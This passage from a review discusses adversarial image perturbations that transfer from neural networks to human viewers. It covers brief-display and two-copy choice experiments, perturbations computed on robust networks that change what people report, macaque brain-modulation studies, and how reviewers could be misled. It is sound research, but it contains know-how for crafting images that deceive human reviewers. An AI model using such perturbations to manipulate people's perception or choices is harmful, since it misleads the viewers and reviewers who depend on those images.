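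Veerabadran and colleagues raise three concerns about the experiment. Participants had only two buttons, so they could not report seeing a third kind of animal or a less convincing cat. The perturbation was larger than those attackers normally use. It might also simply have covered the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog. The control with the flipped perturbation does not rule this out, because an upside-down perturbation no longer covers those parts.

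The false condition partly addresses this, since hiding parts of an aeroplane would not favour the targeted class. But it does not show how much of the extra error on real cats and dogs came from the pull towards the other class and how much from lost detail, though both probably contributed. The 2018 team noticed that the attack often broke up the edges of objects in their adversarial pictures, and that it also strengthened edges, changed textures and exploited dark areas.

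### What happened without a time limit

The 2018 paper attributes the effect to limited viewing time. According to the slides, transfer to people "mostly vanishes" when the picture stays up for longer. There was little direct evidence for this. The team invited readers to check the printed examples themselves and reported one test with a single picture, an altered spider. Four of the six participants who saw it briefly called it a snake. In a later email survey with no time limit, none of the 13 respondents did. The team had picked this picture because it worked well in the brief display.

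The 2023 paper by Veerabadran and colleagues has better data. They recruited 50 people online for an untimed version of the cat-or-dog task. Participants chose the wrong animal on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The 4.6-point difference is small but statistically reliable, and it falls within the range of 4 to 9 points from the timed experiment.

The untimed test doesn't show that time makes no difference, because it used different participants, on their own screens, and only one of the three pairs. It also doesn't support the claim that the effect mostly vanishes without a time limit. Veerabadran and colleagues think that some of the effect, in both versions, may come from the perturbation hiding parts of the animal. A person can look at a picture for a minute and still not see a detail that the noise has covered. If the noise hides some of a cat's distinguishing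 features, people who have to choose between "cat" and "dog" will sometimes answer "dog", even if nothing in the picture looks like a dog. This alone could explain the untimed errors.

People without a time limit still classified more than 86% of the adversarial pictures correctly, resisting the attack far better than either test network did.

### Two readings of human robustness

Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why these images fool people less when they have more time. The first is that people with enough time are fundamentally more robust because of feedback connections, in which case engineers could try to copy the mechanism. The second is that people with time remain highly vulnerable to adversarial examples, but not to these ones, because attacks built on feedforward networks don't transfer to a visual system that is using feedback.

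Both explanations predict the same outcome, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. All ten networks were feedforward, and the team never tried an attack that takes feedback into account. The low error rate is therefore only a lower bound on people's vulnerability.

Showing an image briefly also doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. A person with more time gets more feedback processing, but can also move their eyes to see different parts of the picture sharply and reconsider a first impression. Any of these could explain an improvement.

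Feedback may also be less important than the first reading implies, at least in artificial networks. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared fifteen networks, some with feedback connections, with more than 200 people on cluttered, scrambled and partly hidden objects. Feedback brought the networks closer to human performance, but no more than additional layers did. None of the pictures was adversarial, and feedback in the brain is much richer than in these networks, so the first reading could still be right.

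Other results that seem to favour the first reading share the 2018 experiment's weakness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that six people with no time limit identified more than 93% of pictures covered with geometric patterns. But the researchers had chosen the pattern because it worked against models, and nobody had tried to find one that works on people.

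One result gives some support to the second reading. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) discusses a network that combines views of a picture at several resolutions and is harder to fool than ordinary networks. When attacks fooled this network at ε = 8, the perturbations "not infrequently" changed what people saw too. This observation comes from examining successful attacks, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but it is what we would expect if people's apparent robustness partly reflects the poor quality of the substitutes that attackers have used so far.

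A better test would build the attack on a model that predicts what people see when they have time to look. If strong attacks of this kind also failed, the first reading would become much more plausible. As Elsayed and colleagues point out, such a test would need a new standard of correctness, because the attack could also mislead the unhurried viewers who had supplied the right answers.

### An operator who glances at a screen

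An operator who checks a long queue of images may only glance at each one. The experiment shows that an attacker can influence these quick judgments by attacking a group of publicly available networks, without knowing anything about the operator. Human errors also tended in the same direction as the machine's, so a human check is not fully independent of the machine. But the overlap was small, and most of the pictures that fooled a network did not cause an additional human error.

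The laboratory task was in some ways harder than most real glances, because operators don't normally see a burst of random patterns after 63 milliseconds and can usually look again. But it was also easier in that participants knew the answer was one of two familiar, equally likely things. An operator searching aerial photographs for a rare vehicle expects to find nothing in most of them, and the vehicle may cover only a small part of the picture. The experiment did not measure the error rate for that kind of search.

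The 2018 experiment also didn't measure whether people notice tampering, because participants could only press one of two buttons. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers identified more than 80% of perturbed images at ε = 8, a quarter of the size used in 2018. An operator with time to look would therefore probably see that something was wrong with a picture from the 2018 experiment, even if they were unsure which animal it showed, but it is unknown whether anyone would notice in 63 milliseconds.

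The participants also judged the pictures without seeing a machine's answer, whereas an operator who reviews a detector's output typically sees its label first. If the label is "dog" and the perturbation makes the cat look very slightly more like a dog, both bias the operator toward "dog", and the combined effect could be larger than the 4 to 9 points that the perturbation produced alone.

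## Small perturbations that tilt human choices without a time limit

A person who has time to look at a faintly perturbed photograph of a vase will call it a vase, even if the perturbation makes it look very slightly more like a cat. The vase is so much easier to see that the effect can't be detected from the answer. The 2018 experiment avoided this problem by showing pictures so briefly that people made mistakes. In the later experiments of their 2023 paper, Veerabadran and colleagues instead gave people unlimited time and asked them a question that the vase did not help to answer.

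Participants saw two copies of the same photograph of a vase, each with a different perturbation, and a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" The pictures stayed on the screen until the participant chose one. Someone unaffected by the perturbations would pick the copy perturbed towards "cat" about half of the time, so any influence would shift that rate away from 50%.

The design can detect very small effects because each experiment collects about 37,000 choices, 96 from each person. If everyone guessed, the overall share would rarely differ from 50% by more than half a percentage point.

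The team recruited participants online in North America and mixed eight easy trials into each session, such as a choice between unaltered images of a dog and a cat. It stopped anyone who failed one of these trials (two in Experiment 4) and discarded their answers. The team asked participants to use their own judgment, but also told them that it would compare their answers with a machine's. Knowing this may have encouraged some to look for what a machine might see.

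The team made the perturbations by attacking six ImageNet networks together. At each gradient step they randomly rotated, shrank and shifted the picture so that the perturbation would still work on different people's screens. They used four perturbation sizes, ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16, the largest being half the size used in 2018.

### Three comparison images

Experiments 2, 3 and 4 differed in what the team did to the second copy. The table uses "cat" as the target, although the experiments also used others. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far above 50% people chose the copy that matched the question.

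| Experiment | First copy | Second copy | Participants | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a cat, pushed towards "cat" | the same cat, pushed away from "cat" | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | another object, pushed towards "cat" | the same object, with the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | another object, pushed towards "cat" | the same object, pushed towards a third class such as "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

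In Experiment 2, people can sensibly judge which of two cat pictures looks more like a cat. But the perturbation might have sharpened one copy and blurred the other, and a cat is easier to recognize in a sharper picture.

In Experiment 3, both copies carry the same perturbation, but it is mirrored in one of them, so differences in the strength or texture of the noise cannot explain people's choices. The mirrored perturbation no longer lines up with the picture, which could make it more or less visible. When the team tested this, people did see the targeted copies as more distorted, but a further control suggested that they were not using the distortion to choose.

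Experiment 4 deals with both problems. Participants saw each pair in alternating blocks that asked either which copy looked more like a cat or which looked more like a truck. A participant who always picked the sharper copy, or the more distorted one, would be right on one question and wrong on the other, and would average 50%. Participants instead changed their choices with the question. The main objection of Dujmović and colleagues to the guessing experiments, that participants could eliminate implausible labels from a list, also doesn't apply here. The drawback is that it is unclear what it means for one of two omelettes to look more like a cat, so participants may have interpreted the question in different ways.

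The team also found no sign that a few unusual images explained the result in Experiment 4, or that people responded more to the more conspicuous perturbations. When they shuffled the data, the effects disappeared.

### How the bias varies

The bias grew with ε in all three experiments. At ε = 2, no colour value changes by more than 1% of its range, yet people in Experiment 4 chose the targeted copy on 52% of trials. The bias at this size was small but statistically reliable in every experiment. The bias in Experiment 4 averaged 5 to 7 points over all four perturbation sizes, so if each size had the same number of trials, the three larger sizes must have averaged roughly 6 to 9 points.

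The size of the bias also depended on the target class. Experiments 2 and 3 used cat, dog, bird and bottle as targets, with a separate group of about 100 people for each. Experiment 4 paired sheep with chair, dog with bottle, cat with truck, and elephant with clock. All twelve groups showed a reliable bias, but it was larger for some classes than others, and in Experiments 3 and 4 it also rose faster with ε for some classes.

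A neural network would also be little help in picking the images that affect people most. The pairs that most affected a network not used to create the attack tended to affect people more too, but the correlation was only 0.13 to 0.29, depending on the experiment.

### What 55 choices in 100 amount to

A bias of 5 points means people pick the targeted copy about 55 times in 100 instead of 50. The result would be the same if the perturbation determined 10 of the 100 choices and people chose at random in the other 90.

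Veerabadran and colleagues gave a network the same kind of choice as the people in Experiment 4. At ε = 2, the network followed the perturbation on 85.3% of trials, even though the attack was built on other networks. If every choice the perturbation didn't decide was a coin toss, it decided about 71 in 100 of the network's choices and about 4 in 100 of the people's. Inattention explains little of this gap. If participants had clicked at random on one trial in five, their rate on the remaining trials would still be only 52.5%.

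The gap is even wider when people have to name the object. The network's label changes from "vase" to "cat", but people still see a vase. Even at ε = 16, participants who classified single altered images made relatively few errors. Similarly, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found that small perturbations from standard networks barely change the categories people report, though perturbations from robust networks can have much larger effects.

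Here "influenced" means only that choices, averaged over many people and pictures, leaned towards the class the attack had targeted. The participants were not misled about what the picture showed, and most probably did not know why they had chosen as they did. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, write that people typically felt their choice was arbitrary. They suggest that the brain picks up a hint of cat too weak to reach awareness, which is plausible, since people often use signals they cannot report.

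The average also doesn't show how many people would have mentioned the hint unprompted, because participants had to choose a copy even if they saw no difference. The experiment in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* includes a "Cannot tell" button to separate lucky guesses from real recognition. Lucky guesses cannot explain the bias between the two copies, because they average out at 50%, but with such a button many participants might have declined to choose.

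### Which networks produce images that work on people

Veerabadran and colleagues then asked which properties of a network make its perturbations affect people, and compared convolutional networks with self-attention networks. A convolutional network applies small filters across the picture and combines their results layer by layer, somewhat like the early visual cortex. A self-attention network cuts the picture into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the start, which is quite unlike the visual cortex. The two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.3% and 86.6%.

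In a repeat of Experiment 4, people chose the targeted copy 51.5% of the time when the perturbations came from convolutional networks and 52.5% when they came from self-attention networks. Both rates were reliably above chance, but they did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.062).

Experiment 5 directly compared perturbations computed on two different kinds of network. The 396 participants saw two versions of the same photograph, both perturbed toward the same class with ε = 16. They chose the self-attention version more often than chance, by 10 to 13 percentage points.

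The team's explanation is that the self-attention model relies more on shape than the convolutional one does, which makes it closer to people, who rely mostly on shape. On a test that measures whether a network relies on an object's shape or its surface texture, the self-attention model scored 46.9% for shape and the convolutional one 41.7%. The self-attention perturbations also contained more edges, often along outlines already in the picture, and people tended to choose the copy whose perturbation had stronger edges.

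This is suggestive, but two models are too few to establish that shape is the cause. They also differed in other ways, including their resistance to ordinary image noise, and the correlation between edges and preference was only 0.16. Unlike in Experiment 4, both copies in Experiment 5 had the same target, so a participant who simply liked crisper outlines would have produced the same result without seeing anything cat-like in either. That might be why the preference was so much larger than the one-point difference in the repeat of Experiment 4.

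The results show that an attack can affect people without imitating the anatomy of the visual system. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images, beyond simple properties such as brightness and contrast. This gives some support to Ilyas and colleagues' view that perturbations contain real features of the target class.

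### Independent evidence

No other group seems to have published a direct replication of the two-copy task by late 2026. The evidence for the effect therefore comes mainly from the team's own experiments, which found it repeatedly with different comparison images and more than a thousand participants. *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) corrects the paper's image credits and adds missing references.

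Independent evidence shows that larger perturbations can cause outright errors even when people have no time limit. In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues asked 300 people in each of two experiments to name handwritten digits. An attack that changes a limited set of pixels reduced accuracy from 96.8% to 94.2%. The fast gradient sign method, which changes the whole image, reduced it from 97.8% to 82.7%.

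But the researchers deliberately picked heavily altered digits. In the second experiment, the average change per pixel was 38% of the brightness range, or about 96 on the scale from 0 to 255, six times the largest ε in the two-copy experiments. They also had no flipped or mirrored control, so people may have lost accuracy only because that much noise makes a digit hard to read, and the result doesn't show that they made the network's mistake.

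Harding and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar a clean digit and its altered version looked. With the limited-pixel attack, ratings fell as the alteration grew, so people evidently noticed changes that hardly affected how they read the digit. But they could compare the altered digit with the clean original, which a reviewer usually can't do.

A more recent experiment limits what one can infer from a shared bias. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out that an image made for a network can affect people even if people and the network agree only partly on where one category ends and another begins. Using four robust networks, they searched for pictures that two of the networks confidently classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a garbage truck. They made the pictures with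 an image generator trained on photographs, but some looked unnatural. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit.

Each network predicted an individual's choices at about chance, between 48.6% and 51.3%, whereas the majority choice of the other participants predicted them about 86% of the time. The four networks had to average about 50%, because each person chose between the answers of two networks that disagreed, and so always agreed with one and disagreed with the other. Their scores are informative only in that none did clearly better than the rest.

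The fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. People and networks therefore often agree, but an attacker who uses a network to predict a person's choices will often be wrong.

### The worry about steering people

Veerabadran and colleagues warn that someone could use such perturbations to bias what people perceive or choose in daily life. The effect on any one viewer would be small, but software can produce the images automatically and aim each at a chosen result, and these effects could add up across a large population. Viewers would probably take the perturbation for noise, if they saw it at all. The team gives the example of a politician's photograph. Their results suggest that an attack could make the politician look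 slightly more like a cat, but the much more important question of whether one could make the politician look more trustworthy is still open.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who worked on the experiments, said in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* that the targeted manipulation of people by AI is one of his biggest fears. He thinks that video, audio and text generated for him personally, from his online history, would be very hard to resist. He sees the two-copy result as a hint that the brain may be open to the kind of precise control that researchers already have over artificial networks, and he wants people to worry more about "manipulative superstimuli".

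He also tried the task on his audience, using a pair with ε = 2. He estimated that about 50% more people raised their hands for the copy aimed at "cat" than for the other, a 60 to 40 split. This makes the effect look several times larger than it was in the experiments, where the bias at this perturbation size was only 2 to 3 percentage points. The demonstration is weak evidence because it used one pair of pictures and people could see each other's hands.

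These results may not carry over to real decisions, which rarely involve two copies of one picture. The experiments removed every other reason to prefer one option, which is why such a faint signal could matter. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that, under ordinary viewing, the main content of an image is so strong that the perturbation does not affect people's answers.

A simple model gives an idea of how quickly the influence would fade as people's existing preference grows stronger. Suppose a person chooses whichever option seems better, and that random variation in this impression follows a bell curve. To turn a 50–50 choice into 55–45, a perturbation must shift the impression by about 0.13 standard deviations. The table shows the effect of the same shift against an option that people already prefer.

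| Share choosing the preferred option without the push | Share with the push against it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| 60% | 55.1% | 4.9 points |
| 90% | 87.6% | 2.4 points |
| 99% | 98.6% | 0.4 points |

Nobody has tested whether the effect would be the same size outside the laboratory. If it were, it would matter mostly for close choices. An analyst ranking several indistinct shapes by how much each resembles a vehicle faces a choice a little like the participants', unlike an analyst naming the object in a clear photograph.

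Steering opinions also requires more than a change in how an image looks, and for now there are better tools for it than a perturbation of two brightness levels. Most of the evidence that AI can change people's opinions comes from other kinds of content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites laboratory studies in which interacting with an AI system measurably changed people's beliefs, and says that such systems often persuade at least as well as non-experts. There is far less evidence about images. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes research on the psychological impact of AI-generated images as "very limited", even though the content of those images is plainly visible.

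## Images designed on robust networks that change what people see

Perturbations computed on ordinary networks shift people's choices by a few percentage points. Gaziv and colleagues got a far larger effect by computing them on robust networks, which adversarial training has made harder to fool. They showed people altered photographs of animals for a fifth of a second. People usually misidentified the animal, and when the team chose a particular other animal as the target, people usually named that one.

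Networks that resist attack are better than ordinary ones for designing images that change what people see. An ordinary network often changes its answer because of faint patterns that mean little to a person. Adversarial training makes a network disregard most of these patterns, so an attacker has to change more of the picture, including features that people also rely on, such as ears, beaks and outlines.

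### A budget for the whole picture

The studies with ε limited how far any single pixel value could move. Gaziv and colleagues instead limited the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of all the squared changes:

√(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ≤ budget

Each δ is the change to one value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the largest possible total is √150,528, or about 388. The experiment's main budget was 30, which, if spread evenly over the picture, changes each value by 30/388 of the scale, or about 20 levels out of 255. The table converts other budgets the same way.

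| Total budget | Change per value if spread evenly (0–255) | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | the most that ε = 2 allows, and the training budget of the most effective robust network |
| 9 | 6 | people start to name the target animal on more than 10% of trials |
| 30 | 20 | the main budget of the experiment |
| 49 | 32 | the most that ε = 32 allows, the limit in the 2018 experiment |
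| 130 | 85 | the typical difference between two ImageNet photographs |
| 388 | 255 | an all-black picture turned all white |

By this measure, the perturbations were smaller than the largest allowed in 2018 and somewhat larger than the largest in the two-copy experiments. The comparison is rough because a total budget lets some pixels change much more than others. With a budget of 30, an attacker could turn 300 pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged, or change a tenth of all values by about 62 levels each. Both would exceed a limit of ε = 20. Gaziv and colleagues could therefore concentrate the change where it had the most effect, such as on an animal's head.

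They chose 30 because they estimated that people still recognise objects after random changes of that size. Researchers had generally assumed that people would also tolerate any other change of that size.

### Nine animals and a fifth of a second

The team used four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with total budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, they computed one perturbation that pushed the network away from the right answer and eight more that each pushed it towards a particular wrong answer.

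The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. No mask followed the picture, and there was no time limit for answering. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle. The team used errors on these trials to measure how often each participant clicked carelessly, and corrected the results accordingly.

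People no longer named the original animal in about 90% of their answers when the perturbation came from the network trained with a budget of 3 and was designed only to steer away from the right answer. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect.

The 90% figure doesn't show whether people saw something specific or just couldn't make out the picture, because someone guessing among nine labels would miss the original 89% of the time. The results for targeted perturbations show that people must often have seen something specific, since they named the animal the team had chosen 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

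The team also tried blending in a real photograph of the target animal, but with a budget of 30 this had no effect. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by 130, so the budget covers less than a quarter of the distance between them. Changes designed on the robust network can alter what people see while being much smaller than blending would require.

The amount of adversarial training also mattered. Images designed on the network trained at a budget of 3 needed a perturbation budget of about 9 before people named the target on more than 10% of trials. Images designed on the network trained at 10 needed about 11, and those designed on the network trained at 1 were much less effective. Some robustness is therefore necessary, but more is not always better.

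The choice of starting picture mattered less. People named the target 51% of the time when the team started from photographs of the same animals from another source, and 55% of the time with miscellaneous pictures from the internet and social media. When the team started from pure noise, the rate was 70%, although the results for some animals were often unconvincing.

Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. In the 2018 experiment, by contrast, the much smaller effect was attributed to the short display. In 800 milliseconds, people have time to move their eyes, and feedback in the brain has started long before then. The images evidently don't depend on a brief glance, though nobody in this experiment had unlimited time.

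People were still harder to fool than a second robust network of the same type, trained separately. They typically needed about twice as much perturbation for the same effect. A perturbation strong enough to change a person's answer will therefore tend to fool this kind of network as well, so an attacker could use one image against both a machine and its human reviewer.

### Misled, or shown another picture

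Suppose a photograph of a dog is altered and a participant reports seeing a bird. Gaziv and colleagues count this as a disruption of perception because they compare the answer with the original photograph's label. But if most people who look at the altered picture see a bird, one could equally say that it is now a picture of a bird and that the participant answered correctly.

Whether "bird" is a mistake depends on what the picture is for. If the task is to describe the pixels, the participant may have made no mistake. But a reviewer uses a photograph as evidence about a place, and if the camera was pointed at a dog, "bird" is wrong, however bird-like the pixels have become. The altered image has misled the reviewer, even if they looked carefully.

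Forgers have always been able to change what people see in a photograph by retouching it. Software can now find a small change that has this effect without any human judgment about what a bird looks like, and leave most of the photograph as it was. This requires access to the digital file, and an attacker with that access could also substitute a different photograph. A small change would have the advantage that the background still matches other pictures of the same place.

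The experiment did not test whether people noticed the tampering. A change of 20 levels per value is probably visible to someone looking for it, but people may not recognize it as tampering if it looks like fur or feathers rather than static.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence on how often attacks change what people see in a picture. The team trained a very robust network on CIFAR-10 and attacked all 10,000 test pictures at ε = 8. The network misclassified 2,629 of them. Three team members labelled the altered versions of those pictures and rated their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the originals. GPT-4 labelled the altered versions as a fourth rater.

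The three people labelled about 64% of the altered pictures correctly, and their average accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals. GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. If people labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

The team called a picture invalid unless at least two of the four raters labeled the original object correctly, or one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures. For 39% of them, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, and the team called these "deceptive". The rest were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

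So roughly 280 of the 10,000 attacked pictures, or just under 3%, led most of the raters to make the same mistake as the network. The share is small, but the attack was aimed only at the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their figures do not show how people would do if attacked directly. The pictures are also tiny, at 32 by 32 pixels, so altering a few pixels can remove a cat's ears. The 90% is a rough estimate because it comes from three raters who all worked on the project.

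Bartoldson and colleagues recommend leaving out the invalid images when scoring networks. They treat these as different pictures, because a network shouldn't be penalized for failing to detect an object that is no longer there. This is sensible for a benchmark but doesn't help a reviewer, who gets the deceptive picture without the original.

### Evidence from brain recordings

Images designed on robust networks may change what people see because the networks respond to some of the same features as the brain. Two papers from 2025 looked for evidence of this in brain activity.

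McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, used existing brain scans of four people who had each viewed the same 1,000 pictures. They fitted each of 14 ordinary networks and several robust ones to predict activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The ordinary networks predicted this activity about equally well, and the robust ones performed broadly the same, so prediction accuracy gave little reason to prefer any of them as a model of the brain.

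The networks differed much more when the researchers attacked the predictions. Image changes within a total budget of 5, too small for people to notice in a pilot test, could make an ordinary network predict a very different response from the face area. Shuffled noise of the same size had little or no effect. Real brain responses are fairly stable under small irrelevant changes, so the ordinary networks had probably made good predictions partly for the wrong reasons. The robust networks were much more stable.

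Perturbations from one ordinary network also had little effect on the predictions of another, while those from robust networks transferred better, particularly to other robust networks. When the researchers allowed larger changes, the robust networks altered the pictures in recognisable ways. Pictures aimed at the face area became either more or less face-like, and some aimed at the place area turned people into background.

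This fits the explanation that robust networks share more features with human vision. But the robust networks in this comparison were all versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training, so some of the transfer between them may come from their shared design. McNeal and Ratan Murty also only predicted how the brain would respond to the altered pictures, and they leave testing this with brain scans to later experiments.

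The other team did test its predictions on brains, using monkeys. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), the team recorded from electrodes in three macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area at the top of the visual system important for recognising objects. On the first day, a monkey viewed at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight, the team fitted a robust network to the responses at about ten recording sites and used it to compute perturbations for new photographs. The next day, they showed the monkey the new photographs with and without the perturbations.

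The researchers tried to raise activity at chosen sites without affecting the others. In one set of examples, each targeting a single site, activity rose by 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations on average. A site's whole normal range covers about 4. One site that normally fired between 54 and 294 times per second averaged 514. When the researchers targeted arbitrary combinations of sites, the typical shift was 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times as large as the unwanted changes. The shift was nearly as large when they showed the pictures in quick succession to imitate eye movements across a scene.

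An attacker normally can't compute a gradient through a brain. This experiment approximated one by fitting a network to one animal's brain and computing the gradient through the network. The network consistently predicted larger effects than the team measured. The method also required electrodes in the animal's brain and a new perturbation for every picture, because no single pattern worked on all of them.

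The monkeys did not report what they saw, so it is unknown whether the perturbations changed their perception. Most of the altered photographs looked nearly the same as the originals to the researchers, who suggest that many different states of this brain area may correspond to the same percept. If so, a large change in neural activity does not imply that the viewer is misled.

### Images that divide people

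People do not all see an ambiguous picture the same way, and an attacker could try to exploit the differences. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated handwritten digits that lie on the boundary between two categories. In one of their methods, an image generator alters a digit so that one network confidently classifies it as, say, a 3 while another classifies it as a 7. The generator has learned what handwriting looks like, which keeps the image from becoming noise.

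The team showed 20,000 such digits to 400 people online and kept the data of 246 who passed attention checks, a total of 116,715 answers. For close to 80% of the digits, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended numbers. The team counted a digit as successfully dividing people if it met this standard and each of the two numbers received at least 10% of the answers. The 10% requirement is a low bar because each digit had about six answers on average, so one dissenter was usually enough.

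The more worrying result is that images can be tailored, to a limited degree, to individuals. Networks trained on one person's answers predicted that person's answers about 5 percentage points better than a network trained on everyone's. In a second experiment, the team collected 500 answers from each of 18 people, trained a network for each person, and generated new digits meant to make two particular people give opposite answers. Compared with the general set, these digits divided a pair only about 3% more often, but when they did, the split went in the intended direction about 12% more often.

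These digits have no correct answer, so participants' responses to them can't be counted as errors. The gains were also small given the amount of data needed. Still, Wei and colleagues show that a few hundred answers from one person give some information about how that person reads ambiguous images, and that a generator can make some use of it. An attacker who could observe a reviewer's past decisions would have this kind of data.

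### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

The results so far might suggest that robust networks classify images roughly as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this harder by searching for "controversial images", pictures on which two of four robust networks confidently disagree. If one of the networks classifies images as people do, people should choose the same label as that network.

The search used eight classes: indigo bunting, tailed frog, golden retriever, lion, container ship, garbage truck, race car and military plane. There were six pairs of networks, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination, for a total of 1,008 images. Each participant judged 168 of them and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Each image received ten judgments.

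People mostly agreed with one another about these images, but each network predicted their choices at about chance. The networks did no better on the clearest pictures. When all ten people gave the same answer, each network agreed with them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks agreed with them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority answer among other viewers matched theirs about 93% of the time. A finer measure that took confidence into account showed a weak correspondence with people for two of the four networks.

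Although the four networks' scores had to average about 50%, any one network could have scored much higher. In simulations where people classified images just as one network did, with a realistic amount of variation, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. With real people, none of the networks came close.

Testing a network on images designed to expose its mistakes makes it look worse than it usually is. When the team tested each of the four networks on images designed to make the other three disagree, its agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. The 17 robust networks that weren't used to make the images agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time. On average, two of these networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they disagreed with one another about as often as with people. The more robust ones did not agree with people more often than the others did.

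### How both results can hold

Gaziv and colleagues used a robust network to change people's answers, but Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks could not predict people's answers. These results are compatible because an attack needs only a partial overlap between the network and the brain.

In a simple model, a network and a person both decide between "dog" and "bird" by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. Their weight vectors have the same length but point in different directions. An attack that moves the picture in the direction of the network's weights also changes the person's score, by the change in the network's score times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

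If the cosine is 0.5, the person needs twice the perturbation for the same effect, which is about what Gaziv and colleagues measured. Two sets of random weights for 150,528 values would typically have a cosine of about 1/388, so the attack would have almost no effect on the person. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore far above chance, though well short of a complete match.

Suppose two networks each have a cosine of 0.5 with the person. To find a picture that the first classifies as a bird and the second as a dog, the search moves in the direction of the first network's weights minus the second's. The person's score changes by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, because whatever both networks share equally with the person cancels out. The networks' disagreement comes entirely from their other features. The person still sees something in the picture, but what they see depends on features the search did not control, so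 their answer will match each network about half the time.

Brains and networks are not linear, so the 0.5 is only an illustration. But the model gives a reason why people's answers did not favor either network. In each of the six pairs, between 42.1% and 57.9% of people's answers matched a given network, and no pair differed reliably from an even split. The 17 other networks' average agreement with people was 67.3%, which is between chance and people's agreement with each other, as one would also expect from a partial overlap.

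Two other differences between the studies may contribute. Gaziv and colleagues stayed within a fixed distance of a real photograph, while Reznik and colleagues used whatever their image generator could produce, including pictures far from any photograph, where adversarial training does not directly constrain a network's answers. The studies also used different kinds of robust network. Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained against perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel. Gaziv and colleagues found that images designed on such networks affected people significantly less than images designed on networks trained with a limit on the total change. Networks of the second kind might therefore have done better on the disputed images, but nobody has checked.

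The two results imply that an attacker can use a robust network to produce images that will mislead many people, but cannot reliably use it to predict what a given person will say about a given image. The attacker can compensate by producing many candidate images and testing them on a few people first. A defender cannot replace human reviewers with a robust network and expect the same judgments.

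### How robust the best networks are

Robust networks still often fail against the kinds of attack they are built to resist. The usual test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each network. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank networks. The table lists the four networks Reznik and colleagues used to make their images, followed by three of the strongest on the leaderboard.

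| Network | Pictures | ε | Correct, clean | Correct, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 4 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 4 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 4 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 4 | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| MeanSparse Swin-L | ImageNet | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

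At ε = 4, where no pixel value changes by more than 1.6% of its range, the best ImageNet network in the table still misclassifies almost 40% of images. About half of those errors would occur without any attack.

The scores have hardly moved for two years. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the leaderboard in July 2026 and found that its newest network dated from 2024. Adversarial training on web-scale collections of pictures has produced higher ImageNet scores than those listed. Listed scores can also be too high. One CIFAR-10 network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under the strongest attack known against it, which put it behind the network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

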